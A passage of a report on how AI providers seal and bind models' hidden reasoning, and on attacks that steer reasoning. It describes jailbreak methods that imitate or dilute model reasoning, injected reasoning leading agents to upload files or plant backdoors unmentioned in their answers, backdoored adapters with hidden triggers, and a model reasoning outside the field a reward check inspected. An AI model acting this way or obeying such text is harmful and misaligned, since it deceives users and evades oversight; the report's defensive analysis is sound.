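Every Claude model launched since 28 September 2026 has had the account check. If an account sends a block that one of these models produced for a different account, the API drops the block without returning an error, and the model answers without it. Under the proposal by Panfilov and colleagues, the server would reject the block instead. Dropping it is less disruptive for honest customers, but a person who resumes someone else's session may not realise that the model no longer has its earlier reasoning.

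An account is the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so a large company's departments can exchange sessions. This check would not stop them from exchanging a poisoned session.

Before these rules, blocks normally also worked across cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), an incident report from 23 January, describes a fault that stopped them from doing so. The company told customers not to mix traffic between Bedrock, Google's Vertex and its own API until it had fixed the problem. It also warned that blocks from an eight-hour period might keep failing if customers sent them to a different platform.

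Anthropic can also leave out blocks produced by another account that is no longer in good standing. This rule applies to requests to several models whose own blocks have no account restriction, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The server must be able to determine which account produced a block to apply the rule, so some blocks probably identify their account even where Anthropic lets other accounts use them. Panfilov and colleagues similarly suggest that providers should be able to revoke individual blocks after detecting abuse.

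The model rules mostly let reasoning move to newer or more capable models but not back. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines can read only one another's blocks. Opus 5 can read those and its own. Fable 5 can read all of these, plus blocks from Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview. A conversation that moves to Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 from another Claude model keeps its reasoning, but no other model can read what these two produce. (For the 5.2 models, Anthropic states this rule for its own API and for the version that Google manages.)

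Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, so if a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, the API drops those blocks from the requests to Opus and does not charge for them. The client's copy stays unchanged, and Fable can read the blocks again if the conversation moves back. Anthropic does not count a block dropped this way as a change to the history, so both models' reasoning stays valid.

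These rules do more to stop weaker models from reading a strong model's reasoning than the reverse. Every Claude model still reads blocks from Haiku 4.5, the model that produced the planted instruction in the second demonstration by Panfilov and colleagues. Whether the account check applies depends on which model produced the block, and it doesn't apply to Haiku 4.5's. It is unclear from Anthropic's documentation whether a newer model's prefix check covers blocks from models that never had one. If it doesn't, the newer model could still accept an older model's block from a different conversation.

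### Google's rules for thought signatures

In *사고 서명*, the current Korean edition of the Google Cloud guide to thought signatures, Google tells developers to return each signature within the same conversation history, model and project. If a client edits an earlier turn, changes the system instructions or tool descriptions partway through, or sends a signature to an incompatible model or project, the service leaves the mismatched reasoning out of the model's context, but the request still succeeds. The corresponding part of the earlier English edition, from June 2026, contains none of these rules.

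The current guide also has a rule for altered signatures, which the June edition lacked. A truncated or corrupted signature now produces an error, while a genuine signature in the wrong conversation has no effect.

Under Google's guide, a signature works only with the model family and tier that produced it. The guide gives two examples: a Flash-Lite model can't use reasoning from a Flash or Pro model, and an older family can't use reasoning from a newer one. In July, by contrast, Panfilov and colleagues found that all six Gemini models in their main test could use one another's reasoning, including a Flash-Lite model that read reasoning from Pro. Both of Google's examples involve reasoning moving to a weaker or older model, so it's unclear whether a Pro model can still use reasoning from Flash-Lite.

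Thought signatures never expire, and Google tells developers that they can save a conversation and resume it later. Google can start using a new key at any time as long as it keeps the old ones for decryption. Retiring the old keys, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend, would break signatures that Google has promised will last.

The new rules matter more from Gemini 3.5 Flash on, because the service passes reasoning from earlier turns to the model by default. Google still exempts invented function calls, so the binding covers only genuine reasoning.

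### OpenAI's rules and the conflicting results

Published evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI ties reasoning blocks to the account that produced them. On 24 February 2026, Kankute and colleagues reported an incident in which blocks from another organisation failed, but blocks worked across accounts in Green's tests in May and in tests by Panfilov and colleagues in July.

The conflict might come from a difference in setup, though nobody has tested this. Kankute and colleagues describe an example in which GPT-5.1 Codex ran in two regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with its own key, whereas Panfilov and colleagues used OpenAI's own API.

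Developers had trouble finding out what the rule was. In *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked whether a conversation could move between OpenAI, Azure and the intermediary OpenRouter. Another posted their own encrypted output and invited people from other organisations to try it, but wrote that nobody had yet done so. They added that a request could succeed even if the server had dropped the reasoning without reporting it. OpenAI's technical reference describes the encrypted field as a way to continue a conversation without storage, and its description mentions no limit on accounts or models.

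OpenAI's current developer guide is clearer. Its rules for removing misplaced reasoning items effectively bind each block to the account, the model family and, from GPT-6.2 on, the conversation. Other customers can't use a block from a published session, but they don't get the kind of error that appeared in February.

Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's conversation check lets a client delete whole items. In the invoice conversation, the client could remove the turn with the instruction about 2024 and keep the reasoning that followed. This makes it easier for customers to shorten their histories, but the check can't show that a history is complete.

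### How the deployed checks compare with P1 to P4

The table compares the documented checks with the four properties. DeepSeek is missing because it returns reasoning as plain text and documents no such check.

| Provider | P1: order | P2: nothing missing in between | P3: leak monitoring | P4: no second use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, where it enforces the prefix check | Appears to meet it | Appears to meet it, except where the API itself compacts the history or drops a block | Not documented | Does not meet it |
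| OpenAI, from GPT-6.2 on | Probably meets it | Does not meet it, because clients can delete whole items | Not documented | Does not meet it |
| Google, under its current guide | Probably meets it | Unclear | Not documented | Does not meet it |

For Google, P2 is unclear because the guide tells developers to send either the full history or none of its reasoning and function calls. Google warns that a partial history may make the model perform worse, but doesn't say whether the service would drop the reasoning that remains.

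None of the three companies has documented the leak monitoring that P3 describes. Anthropic mentions classifiers that look for distillation, which might catch some of the same people, but it doesn't mention comparing published text with recovered reasoning. P4 fails for all three because they expect clients to return the same blocks repeatedly, so a customer can still replay their own conversation in full and in order.

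The mechanisms behind these checks are largely unknown. A provider could store a hash of the whole prefix inside the block, chain the blocks together as Panfilov and colleagues propose, or keep a record on its servers. The choice affects what a mistake or a stolen key would expose. There are no compatibility tests newer than July 2026, so the table relies almost entirely on the companies' own descriptions.

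## Hijacked thinking that involves no tampering

Tags and bindings show whether a reasoning block is unaltered and in its original place. They can't reveal bad reasoning that the model itself wrote and that is still in its original conversation. A model can write such reasoning when an input has steered it or somebody has altered its weights. Models also write some reasoning in ordinary text, outside the protected block.

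The toy check from earlier shows why steered reasoning passes. Suppose text on a shop's web page convinces a shopping agent's model that the customer has approved every purchase. The model writes "pay without asking" in its trace. The tag is 35, as before, and the provider accepts the block when the client returns it unchanged.

Real authenticated encryption gives the same result. Let x* be the input that contains the hostile text, and R* the trace that the model M writes after reading it:

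R* ~ P_M(· | x*)

C = Encrypt(K, N, A, R*)

Decrypt(K, N, A, C) = R*

The attack takes effect in the first line, before the server encrypts anything. Even if binding included the account, the model and a hash of x* in the associated data A, all three would match, because the client returns x* exactly as the model received it.

A prefix check has one use here, which is to keep evidence of the attack in the record. If the client deleted the web page from the history, the reasoning that followed would fail the check. But the check can't distinguish a hostile page from an ordinary one.

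### Three attacks from 2025

In 2025, three teams steered commercial reasoning models using only the text of the user's message. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added text that imitated the reasoning the model shows users. Their 50 test requests asked for criminal methods under the pretext of teaching, and OpenAI's o1 refused 99% of them in January 2025.

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automated a similar attack. A smaller model with its refusals removed wrote and revised the text, with up to ten attempts per request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) got the model to reason at length about a harmless puzzle before it dealt with the harmful request, instead of imitating the model's reasoning.

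The imitated text in the first two attacks is substituted reasoning, but it is in the user's message, which no tag covers. The provider seals only the trace that the model itself then writes.

| Attack | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | 50 of their own | o1 94.6%, o1-pro 97.6%, o3-mini 98.0% (0.8%, 1.2% and 8.4% without the attack) |
| Liang and colleagues | 154 from three test sets | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% as graded by the attacking model, 88% to 100% as graded by GPT-4o |
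| Zhao and colleagues | 100 from one test set | Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%, o4-mini 94%, Grok 3 Mini 100%, Claude 4 Sonnet 94% |

Kuo and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but these models refused few requests even without an attack. R1 refused about 20% of the requests and Gemini fewer than 10%.

The reported success rates depend a good deal on who ran the test and who graded it. When Zhao and colleagues ran the two earlier attacks themselves, H-CoT succeeded on 60% to 66% of requests with three of their models and on 11% with Claude 4 Sonnet. AutoRAN succeeded on 47% with o4-mini and on 5% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures may be too low, because researchers have less reason to get the best out of a rival method. The original figures may be too high, since LLaMA Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, judged only 62% to 96% of AutoRAN's successful answers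 unsafe, depending on the model and test set. Many of the answers were outlines instead of finished material.

### Why steering might work

Both Kuo and colleagues and Liang and colleagues distinguish reasoning about whether to help from reasoning about how to do the task. They argue that text resembling the second kind leads the model to proceed with the task without considering whether it is safe.

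Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with ten harmful requests. They took two 48-token openings of a trace, one weighing safety and one starting on the task, and measured how probable the model found each of them:

average log-probability = (1/48) Σ log P(w_i | z, w_1, …, w_{i−1})

Here w_i is the i-th token of the opening, and z is either the plain request or the attack prompt. With the attack prompt, the average for the safety opening fell from −0.85 to −2.50, which means the typical token probability fell from 43% to 8%. For the task opening, the typical probability rose from 2% to 41%.

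This evidence is weaker than it looks. The safety opening came from the model's response to the plain request, and the task opening came from its response to the attack. Each opening would tend to be more probable after the prompt that produced it, whatever the explanation.

Zhao and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call refusal dilution. Their idea is that a long stretch of harmless reasoning draws the model's attention away from the harmful request and weakens the internal signal that leads to a refusal. They measured that signal in Qwen3-14B as

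s = ⟨h, v⟩

where h is the model's internal activity at the last token of the input and v is a direction in that activity associated with refusing. The signal clearly affects behaviour. Removing it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the model's compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

As the puzzle reasoning grew longer, the signal weakened for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. In a separate test, a model called s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a placeholder, 51% when its reasoning ran to its natural length and 80% when they prompted it to reason for longer.

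However, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Leaderboard* that more reasoning usually makes a model harder to manipulate, because the model has more opportunity to notice the trick. Both claims could be true, since reasoning about a puzzle gives the model little chance to examine the request.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack on GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. It succeeded on 36 of 50 requests at minimal effort, 38 at low and 34 at high. These differences are too small to show that effort affects the attack's success.

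### Results on newer models

The 2025 figures are for models that the companies have since replaced. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested newer ones with 1,500 combinations of known manipulation techniques. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found no universal combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 combinations that an expert put together, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

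The test excluded methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers, so it did not cover AutoRAN or Chain-of-Thought Hijacking as published. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) did include an automated search of that kind. Its most effective method succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Fable 5 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1. These rates are far below 94%, though the requests and graders differ from those of 2025.

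Unlike those two studies, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) specifically targeted the model's reasoning, and its results are less reassuring. Imitated reasoning in the user's message succeeded on more than 80% of harmful requests with o4-mini and OpenAI's two open-weight models, and on 17% to 52% with three GPT-5 models. Plain requests and standard attacks succeeded on at most 4%.

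The plausibility of the reasons given in the text imitating the model's reasoning made little difference. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked on 60% of requests, and plausible ones on 63%. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model identifies its own reasoning by how the text sounds, not by the label marking its source.

They also tested a case much like the shopping agent, in which an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a private file. With an ordinary instruction alone, the agents uploaded the file in 0% to 2% of attempts, except for one small model that did so in 26%. When the page also contained imitated reasoning, the agents uploaded the file in 56% to 70% of attempts.

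*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in two open-weight models asked to summarise a business document. Planted text in the style of MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning got that model to give an attacker remote access in 42% of runs and to insert a backdoor into a shared code repository in 50%. An ordinary instruction with the same aims never succeeded in 50 runs. In about 70% of the runs with the imitated reasoning, the model's final answer didn't mention the planted text, so a user who read only that answer would not have known about it.

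None of these reasoning-specific tests covers a current flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that a newer automated attack beat the methods it was compared with on five of six models, but it doesn't cover a current flagship from these companies either. The newest of the six is GPT-5.

Defences against steering have to examine what the text means. Timm and colleagues recommend monitors that read the model's reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. A provider can run these monitors on encrypted traces because it holds the key, but they would work just as well if the traces were not encrypted.

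Training the model can also help. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of their own attack, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 8%. But a model they trained on four kinds of cover story still complied with 86% to 92% of attacks that used unfamiliar ones. A strict safety instruction cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 96% to 8%, but the model also refused more harmless requests, up from 9.6% to 22.1%.

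### Altered weights

An attacker can also change the model instead of its input. *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack using adapters, small files of extra weights that people attach to an open-weight model to give it new abilities. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes an adapter that supposedly improves reasoning in some field. A model with the adapter attached behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and then produces reasoning and an answer of the attacker's choosing.

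Chang and colleagues report that this worked on several open-weight models. They trained an intermediate version to write harmless reasoning, or even reasoning in favour of refusing, and then give the malicious answer anyway. Anyone reading only its trace would have seen nothing wrong. The final version wrote reasoning that supported the malicious answer.

When a user runs a downloaded model, no request reaches the company that released it, so the company cannot check a tag. The company could ship checking software with the model, but the user controls the machine and could remove the software or read any secret key inside it.

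A hosting service could run the altered model and seal its traces, and every tag would be valid because that model did write the traces. A model name in the associated data would show only what the host called the model, not whether anyone had changed the weights.

A digital signature on the adapter file would let users check, before they run it, who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. That would catch a website that swapped a trustworthy adapter for a malicious one. It wouldn't help in the scenario Chang and colleagues describe, where the publisher is the attacker and would sign the malicious file. They suggest further training on examples of careful safety reasoning, which doesn't require the user to know the trigger phrase.

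### Reasoning in ordinary text and tool calls

A protected block covers only the reasoning inside it. In 2026, a developer testing software built on Anthropic's API posted two examples of what looked like reasoning outside such a block, neither of which had a signature. In one, the model wrote ordinary text between its thinking block and a tool call, setting out what it was going to verify. In the other, it sent a tool some code with comments in which it worked through a problem.

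The developer suspected that the model was moving its reasoning to get around conflicting instructions, but also asked whether the API's formatting might be responsible. Two examples from one person aren't enough to show which explanation is right or how common the behaviour is. The first example could also be an ordinary progress report to the user.

There is much better evidence that models reason in their visible answers. For *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the reasoning mode of six models, or reduced it where they couldn't switch it off, and examined what the models wrote before their final answer. Another model judged whether that text contained at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Its judgements matched human annotators' 98.8% of the time.

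DeepSeek V4 Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Visible reasoning was less common when models chose from a list of answers, and least common for yes-or-no questions. Strictly telling the models to give only the answer raised the average share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost nothing to only about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

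Some models may have learned this during training. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) discusses earlier work in which a model earned a higher reward for answering without reasoning. The training software judged whether the model had reasoned by how the response began, so the model could start in the approved way, reason anyway and still earn the higher reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists such leakage as a fault to look for when testing models that can switch their reasoning on and off.

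These results mostly concern models with reasoning switched off, so they don't show that a model with a working reasoning field hides its real thinking elsewhere. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) suggests that this is rare, at least in open-weight models. Models mentioned a misleading hint in their answer but not in their reasoning in only 0.5% of the cases where the hint had influenced them. Lei and colleagues studied answers to questions, not tool calls, so the example with the code comments is still a single observation.

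The main consequence for tamper evidence is that a client can edit this reasoning like any other visible text. Suppose a model with reasoning switched off adds up some invoices in its answer and writes a subtotal before the total. The client changes the subtotal and asks a follow-up question, and the model continues from the false figure as if it had written it. The answer contains no reasoning block, so there is no tag that could fail.

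### Whether hiding the trace helps

Protected blocks might still indirectly make steering harder. An attacker who can't read a model's reasoning has less to imitate and can't see which safety concerns led to a refusal. Kuo and colleagues question whether companies should display safety reasoning at all, and Panfilov and colleagues note that readable traces could expose how a model decides to refuse.

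Liang and colleagues ran their attack on o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with and without letting the attacker see the displayed reasoning. Over the three test sets, the attack succeeded 297 times out of 308 when the attacker could see the reasoning and 285 times when it couldn't. Without the reasoning, the attacker also needed an average of 0.07 to 0.25 more attempts per success. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's trace, so the reasoning displayed for that model was presumably only a summary, and hiding a full trace might make more difference.

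There is some reason to expect a larger effect. When Ye and colleagues reworded their imitated reasoning to make the same argument in a different style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An attacker who did not know how a model's reasoning sounds would therefore be at a disadvantage.

Attackers can often get a good idea of a model's hidden reasoning style from another model. OpenAI hides the traces of o4-mini and the GPT-5 models, yet imitated reasoning worked on them, possibly because OpenAI's open-weight models, whose traces anyone can read, reason in a similar style. Kuo and colleagues attacked o3-mini, whose API showed no reasoning, with text based on o1's reasoning, and succeeded on 98% of attempts.

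Illendula and colleagues also tested imitations in the style of a different company's model. On MiniMax-M2.5, text in the style of GLM-5.2 succeeded in 20% and 14% of runs on the two tasks, compared with 42% and 50% for text in MiniMax's own style. On GLM-5.2, text in MiniMax's style succeeded in 0% and 2% of runs, compared with 16% and 0% for text in GLM's own style. Secrecy could cut the success rate by half or more if the attacker had to borrow another company's style. However, the text in each model's own style came from that model's own plan for the task, so the difference may be partly due to the plan.

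Any such benefit comes from secrecy rather than integrity. Liang and colleagues got their small reduction by withholding the reasoning from the attacker, without a tag or encryption. A tag on a readable trace would not have the same effect, because an attacker could still study the text. Secrecy also offers little protection against Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which doesn't imitate the model's reasoning.

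## What encryption and editing limits cost developers and users

A provider can detect edits to a trace without hiding it, and hiding it seems to give only modest protection against steering. The companies hide reasoning mainly for other reasons, and their customers bear much of the burden. Developers have to rebuild software that edits conversations, and users and outside researchers can't read the reasoning they pay for.

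### The reasons companies give

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains why the company hid the model's raw reasoning from users. OpenAI hoped to monitor the trace for misbehaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if the model could write freely, so it could not train the trace to comply with its policies. But it didn't want to show users a trace that hadn't been trained to comply. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

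OpenAI wrote that the model must express its thoughts in "unaltered form", meaning that OpenAI itself would not reshape the reasoning through training. The phrase does not refer to tampering. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that OpenAI didn't want users to try to control the model's reasoning, a motive absent from OpenAI's own explanation.

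Anthropic's 2026 explanation of preserved thinking discusses editing as a way to steal reasoning. According to Anthropic, a user who edited the part of the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The company says distillers, who train other models on Claude's reasoning, often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It argues that these models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

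Another reason Anthropic gives for tying blocks to an account is to stop a shared or leaked transcript from exposing private information in the reasoning. This also makes it harder for distillers to take their transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. Both purposes concern who can read the trace, not whether somebody has planted a false one.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing steering when it advises developers to send a file only as a tool result if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it, but no signature enforces this. In these explanations, tampering matters mainly as a way to copy the model, and any protection against planted reasoning is largely a by-product.

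### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's readable, signed reasoning

Anthropic may once have had another reason to detect changes. Its *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) announced that users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, would see its raw reasoning, which Anthropic said would make answers easier to understand and check. Anthropic also said its researchers had looked for deception by comparing a model's reasoning with its output.

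Anthropic's developer guide from October 2025 covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models. For both, the API returned readable reasoning with a signature, in the same response format. The readable field contained the full trace for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only a summary for Claude 4. In either case, developers using tools had to return the reasoning blocks unmodified.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) makes the same comparison. Anthropic also says signatures are significantly longer from Claude 4 on. The extra length fits the change in design, because the newer field has to carry the whole trace rather than just a signature for readable text, which can be short.

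Anthropic evidently signed even fully readable traces to confirm that Claude had written them. The signature can't have been there to keep the text secret, since anyone could read and copy it.

Anthropic had doubts about visible reasoning from the start. It warned that attackers might use the reasoning to plan better jailbreaks. More speculatively, it suggested that a model might learn in training that its reasoning would be shown, and start to hide some of it. Anthropic called the feature a research preview and expected to encrypt parts of the reasoning only rarely, when they contained potentially harmful material on topics such as child safety or dangerous weapons.

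Encryption became standard with Claude 4. In October 2025, Anthropic still told customers who needed the full reasoning "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. According to its current guide, no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers who used to read the trace to improve their prompts have also lost some of that help. In models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of the readable text are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic describes them as particularly useful for improving prompts, but in Claude Mythos Preview the reasoning is summarised from the first word.

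### Rebuilding software that edits conversations

The prefix check affects many developers who have no interest in distillation. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can have legitimate reasons to change an earlier part of a conversation, and it offers an alternative for most of these cases.

| What the developer wants to do | What goes wrong | What Anthropic offers |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten a long history | Reasoning after the shortened part fails the check | Compaction on Anthropic's servers (beta), which can prepare the summary while the agent keeps working |
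| Add a reminder for one turn, then delete it | Deleting the reminder invalidates all later reasoning | A reminder that stays in the history but that the model stops seeing after the next turn (beta) |
| Add or remove a tool | The tool list comes before every block, so all the reasoning fails | Tool changes that leave earlier turns as they were (beta) |
| Switch to another Claude model | The new model may be unable to read the old reasoning | Send the full history anyway; the old model can read its blocks again if the conversation returns to it |
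| Give another company's model a turn | Claude can't use that model's reasoning | Add the other model's turn at the end, as ordinary text and tool calls |

Anthropic thinks compaction, in which the client replaces earlier turns with a summary, is probably the most common reason that developers will have to change their software. According to OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, a client can safely summarise the entire history, because no old reasoning remains to be checked. But many clients summarise only the older turns and keep the latest ones word for word. The reasoning in those latest turns then follows a changed history, so it can fail the check.

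Temporary reminders cause a similar problem. An application might tell the model that the user can't see a tool's output, then delete the message before the next request. Such edits were already inefficient before the prefix check existed, because providers cache the beginning of a conversation to avoid reprocessing it, and an edit invalidates the cache from that point on. Anthropic points out that leaving the history unchanged lets the API use the cache more often, which saves customers money and time. The new rule changes little for developers who already only added to their histories.

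Switching models takes care even when the developer follows Anthropic's advice to keep one complete history. Some models don't accept system messages, which give the model instructions partway through a conversation. The client must omit these messages when it sends requests to such a model and restore them when it switches back, or the check can fail. If a Claude model refuses a request and the application sends it to a permitted fallback model, the fallback model can't read the first model's reasoning.

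Switching between different companies' models can stop a session. In *API Error 400*, a support request, a user of an AI platform reported an invalid signature error after switching from a MiniMax model to Claude Sonnet, and had to restart the session. The platform may have caused the error by sending MiniMax's reasoning to Anthropic as if it were Claude's. But the user also saw the error as conversations grew longer, so switching may not have been the only cause.

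Developers who use an intermediary such as OpenRouter may not know in advance whether an edit will work. OpenRouter says enforcement of the prefix check on Claude Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request. Some providers return an error, and the others could start doing so at any time. OpenRouter passes the error on and does not remove the failing blocks unless the developer turns on an option to do so. It recommends turning that option on for a test session to find where the software changes the history.

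Anthropic recommends removing blocks only as a stopgap, because removing them can significantly increase the number of output tokens. The model may have to work through the same problem again, and the customer pays for the new reasoning. Removing a block also changes the cached conversation from that point on.

A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much an agent can depend on its earlier reasoning. The bug repeatedly dropped thinking blocks from requests. Anthropic reported that Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic attributes to the resulting cache misses. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews. The prefix check did not cause it, but a developer who lets the API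 drop blocks throughout a long task risks the same symptoms.

Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, now handle the new rules automatically, but people who write their own clients have to implement them themselves. Several of the replacement features are still in beta and may be unavailable on some cloud platforms.

### The "invalid signature" outage of January 2026

Checking reasoning also adds a way for the service to fail. On 23 January 2026, more than seven months before the prefix check arrived, genuine thinking blocks began to fail when customers sent them to a cloud platform other than the one that produced them. Anthropic posted its first notice at 05:09 UTC, announced a fix at 07:32, and declared the problem resolved for new requests at 07:47.

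Moving a conversation from one platform to another caused the failure. Each platform worked normally by itself throughout, according to Anthropic. A company might spread its requests across several platforms so that its application keeps running if one fails.

The fix did not repair blocks that customers had already saved. Anthropic's warning covered an eight-hour period that began at midnight UTC, about five hours before the first notice, so some customers may have saved faulty blocks hours before they heard of the problem.

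Many customers could have kept a conversation going by leaving out reasoning from earlier turns. But clients had to return the reasoning for a tool call in progress, so an agent waiting for a tool result could not drop the failing block and continue on another platform.

The fault involved the signature, so a check on readable reasoning could have failed in the same way. But the customer would still have had the text, and could have copied the important parts into an ordinary message and asked Claude to continue from there. When the only copy is encrypted and the server rejects it, the customer can do nothing with it.

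### Records that customers can't read or clean

People who rely on an agent's logs may not learn that the reasoning is missing until they need it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger McCanna describes opening the session records on his computer to inspect the model's reasoning. He found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. He warns readers to know about this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

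His title is a little harsh, since Anthropic's documentation says that the readable version is a summary, but his warning is sound. A company can record what its agent received, wrote and did, but it can't show a customer or a court the reasoning behind a decision, even though it stores the encrypted reasoning on its own machines.

Customers also pay for text they never see, which Willison complained about in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* when OpenAI launched o1. Anthropic likewise charges for the full reasoning rather than the shorter summary, so the billed token count doesn't match the visible text. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered provided a rough check on such bills, since their length usually matched the reported token counts, but ordinary customers can't make a comparable check.

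Asking several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, to include their internal reasoning in the visible response may trigger a refusal, which Anthropic labels "reasoning extraction". The company tells developers to read the summaries in the thinking blocks instead.

Anthropic also offers progress updates, short notes that some models write between tool calls for the person watching. These are more useful to a user waiting for a task to finish than to someone investigating what went wrong. When OpenRouter asked for only these updates, it got an empty block for requests that did not involve repeated use of several tools.

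Removing sensitive material from a log is even harder, because a user can delete a password from the visible text but any later reasoning block might repeat it. Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or personal data to also remove every reasoning block after the first place the material appears. If a password first appears after the fifth of 47 blocks, the developer loses 42 blocks, including many that probably never mentioned it. The same advice applies to text that an attacker has injected.

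Because the reasoning is encrypted, the user can't search it for the password and remove only the blocks that contain it. Even if they could, removing those blocks would change the history, and the prefix check would then reject the later blocks, including harmless ones.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend that people strip all the reasoning from a session before publishing it if the agent had access to anything private. They also advise companies not to keep raw transcripts in shared workspaces, even after cleaning the visible text. Anthropic's account check reduces the danger on its newest models, because a stranger's account can't use the blocks. But the check doesn't help a company find a customer's name in its own stored reasoning if that customer asks for their data to be deleted. Panfilov and colleagues want providers to at least disclose when hidden reasoning contains personal information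 and explain exactly how they protect it.

### Research on closed models

Anthropic expected outside researchers to benefit when it decided to show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* mentions research on why longer reasoning improves a model's performance, whether the reasoning is faithful, and how visible traces affect safety. Researchers can do some of this by reading traces, but many experiments require changing them. For example, a researcher might plant a false step to see whether the answer follows it, or delete half a trace and ask the model whether anything is missing.

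Protected blocks rule out both experiments, so Napa and colleagues, who studied whether models notice edits to their reasoning, could test only open-weight models. Wang and colleagues instead put imitation reasoning in Claude's visible answer, and Brůna and colleagues did the same with Claude and Gemini. A model may treat such text differently from its real reasoning, so these experiments can't show how well Claude would resist an edit to its actual trace.

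Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute for closed ones because models respond very differently to planted text. Newer Claude models do not accept prefilled answers, which protects users but also prevents outsiders from measuring how the models would respond to them. Older Claude models that still accept prefills do so only with thinking turned off.

The prefix check also affects research that edits only the visible conversation. If a researcher replaced one of the assistant's earlier turns in a conversation with Claude Fable 5.2, as Wang and colleagues did with other models, any reasoning after that turn would fail the check. The researcher could delete that reasoning and continue, but then couldn't observe how the model reconciles its earlier thinking with a changed history. Researchers with older accounts can still run such tests on Opus 5.5 and some other models.

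In October 2025, Anthropic offered full reasoning output through its sales team, which would have helped outsiders read traces but not edit them. The companies can run both kinds of experiment on their own models, so outsiders often have to rely on what the companies report. This gap matters because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

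Hidden reasoning even obstructs research into the copying that providers want to prevent. Panfilov and colleagues took a short piece of reasoning recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and placed it at the start of the reasoning of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi's visible answers became more like Claude's, and some matched almost word for word. The researchers suggest that this test could help show whether one model already responds unusually strongly to another's reasoning, though they call their analysis exploratory. They needed an open model whose reasoning they could edit and a closed model's hidden trace, which they obtained through a weakness that Anthropic has since fixed.

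### Whether providers should encrypt reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues found evidence both for and against encryption. It can let a model think through dangerous material without showing it to the user, but it also hides planted instructions and leaked secrets from the people they harm. Commercial motives aside, they think giving users the full reasoning appears preferable for safety, because a large and varied group of users could watch for problems that a small number of safety researchers might miss.

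The main argument for encryption is that it helps prevent distillation. A rival model can learn much more from a trace than from an answer alone, because the trace shows how to reach the answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on material from GPT-5.4 mini. The small model scored 68.4% on a set of mathematics problems when trained on answers alone, and 76.0% when the training material also included reasoning.

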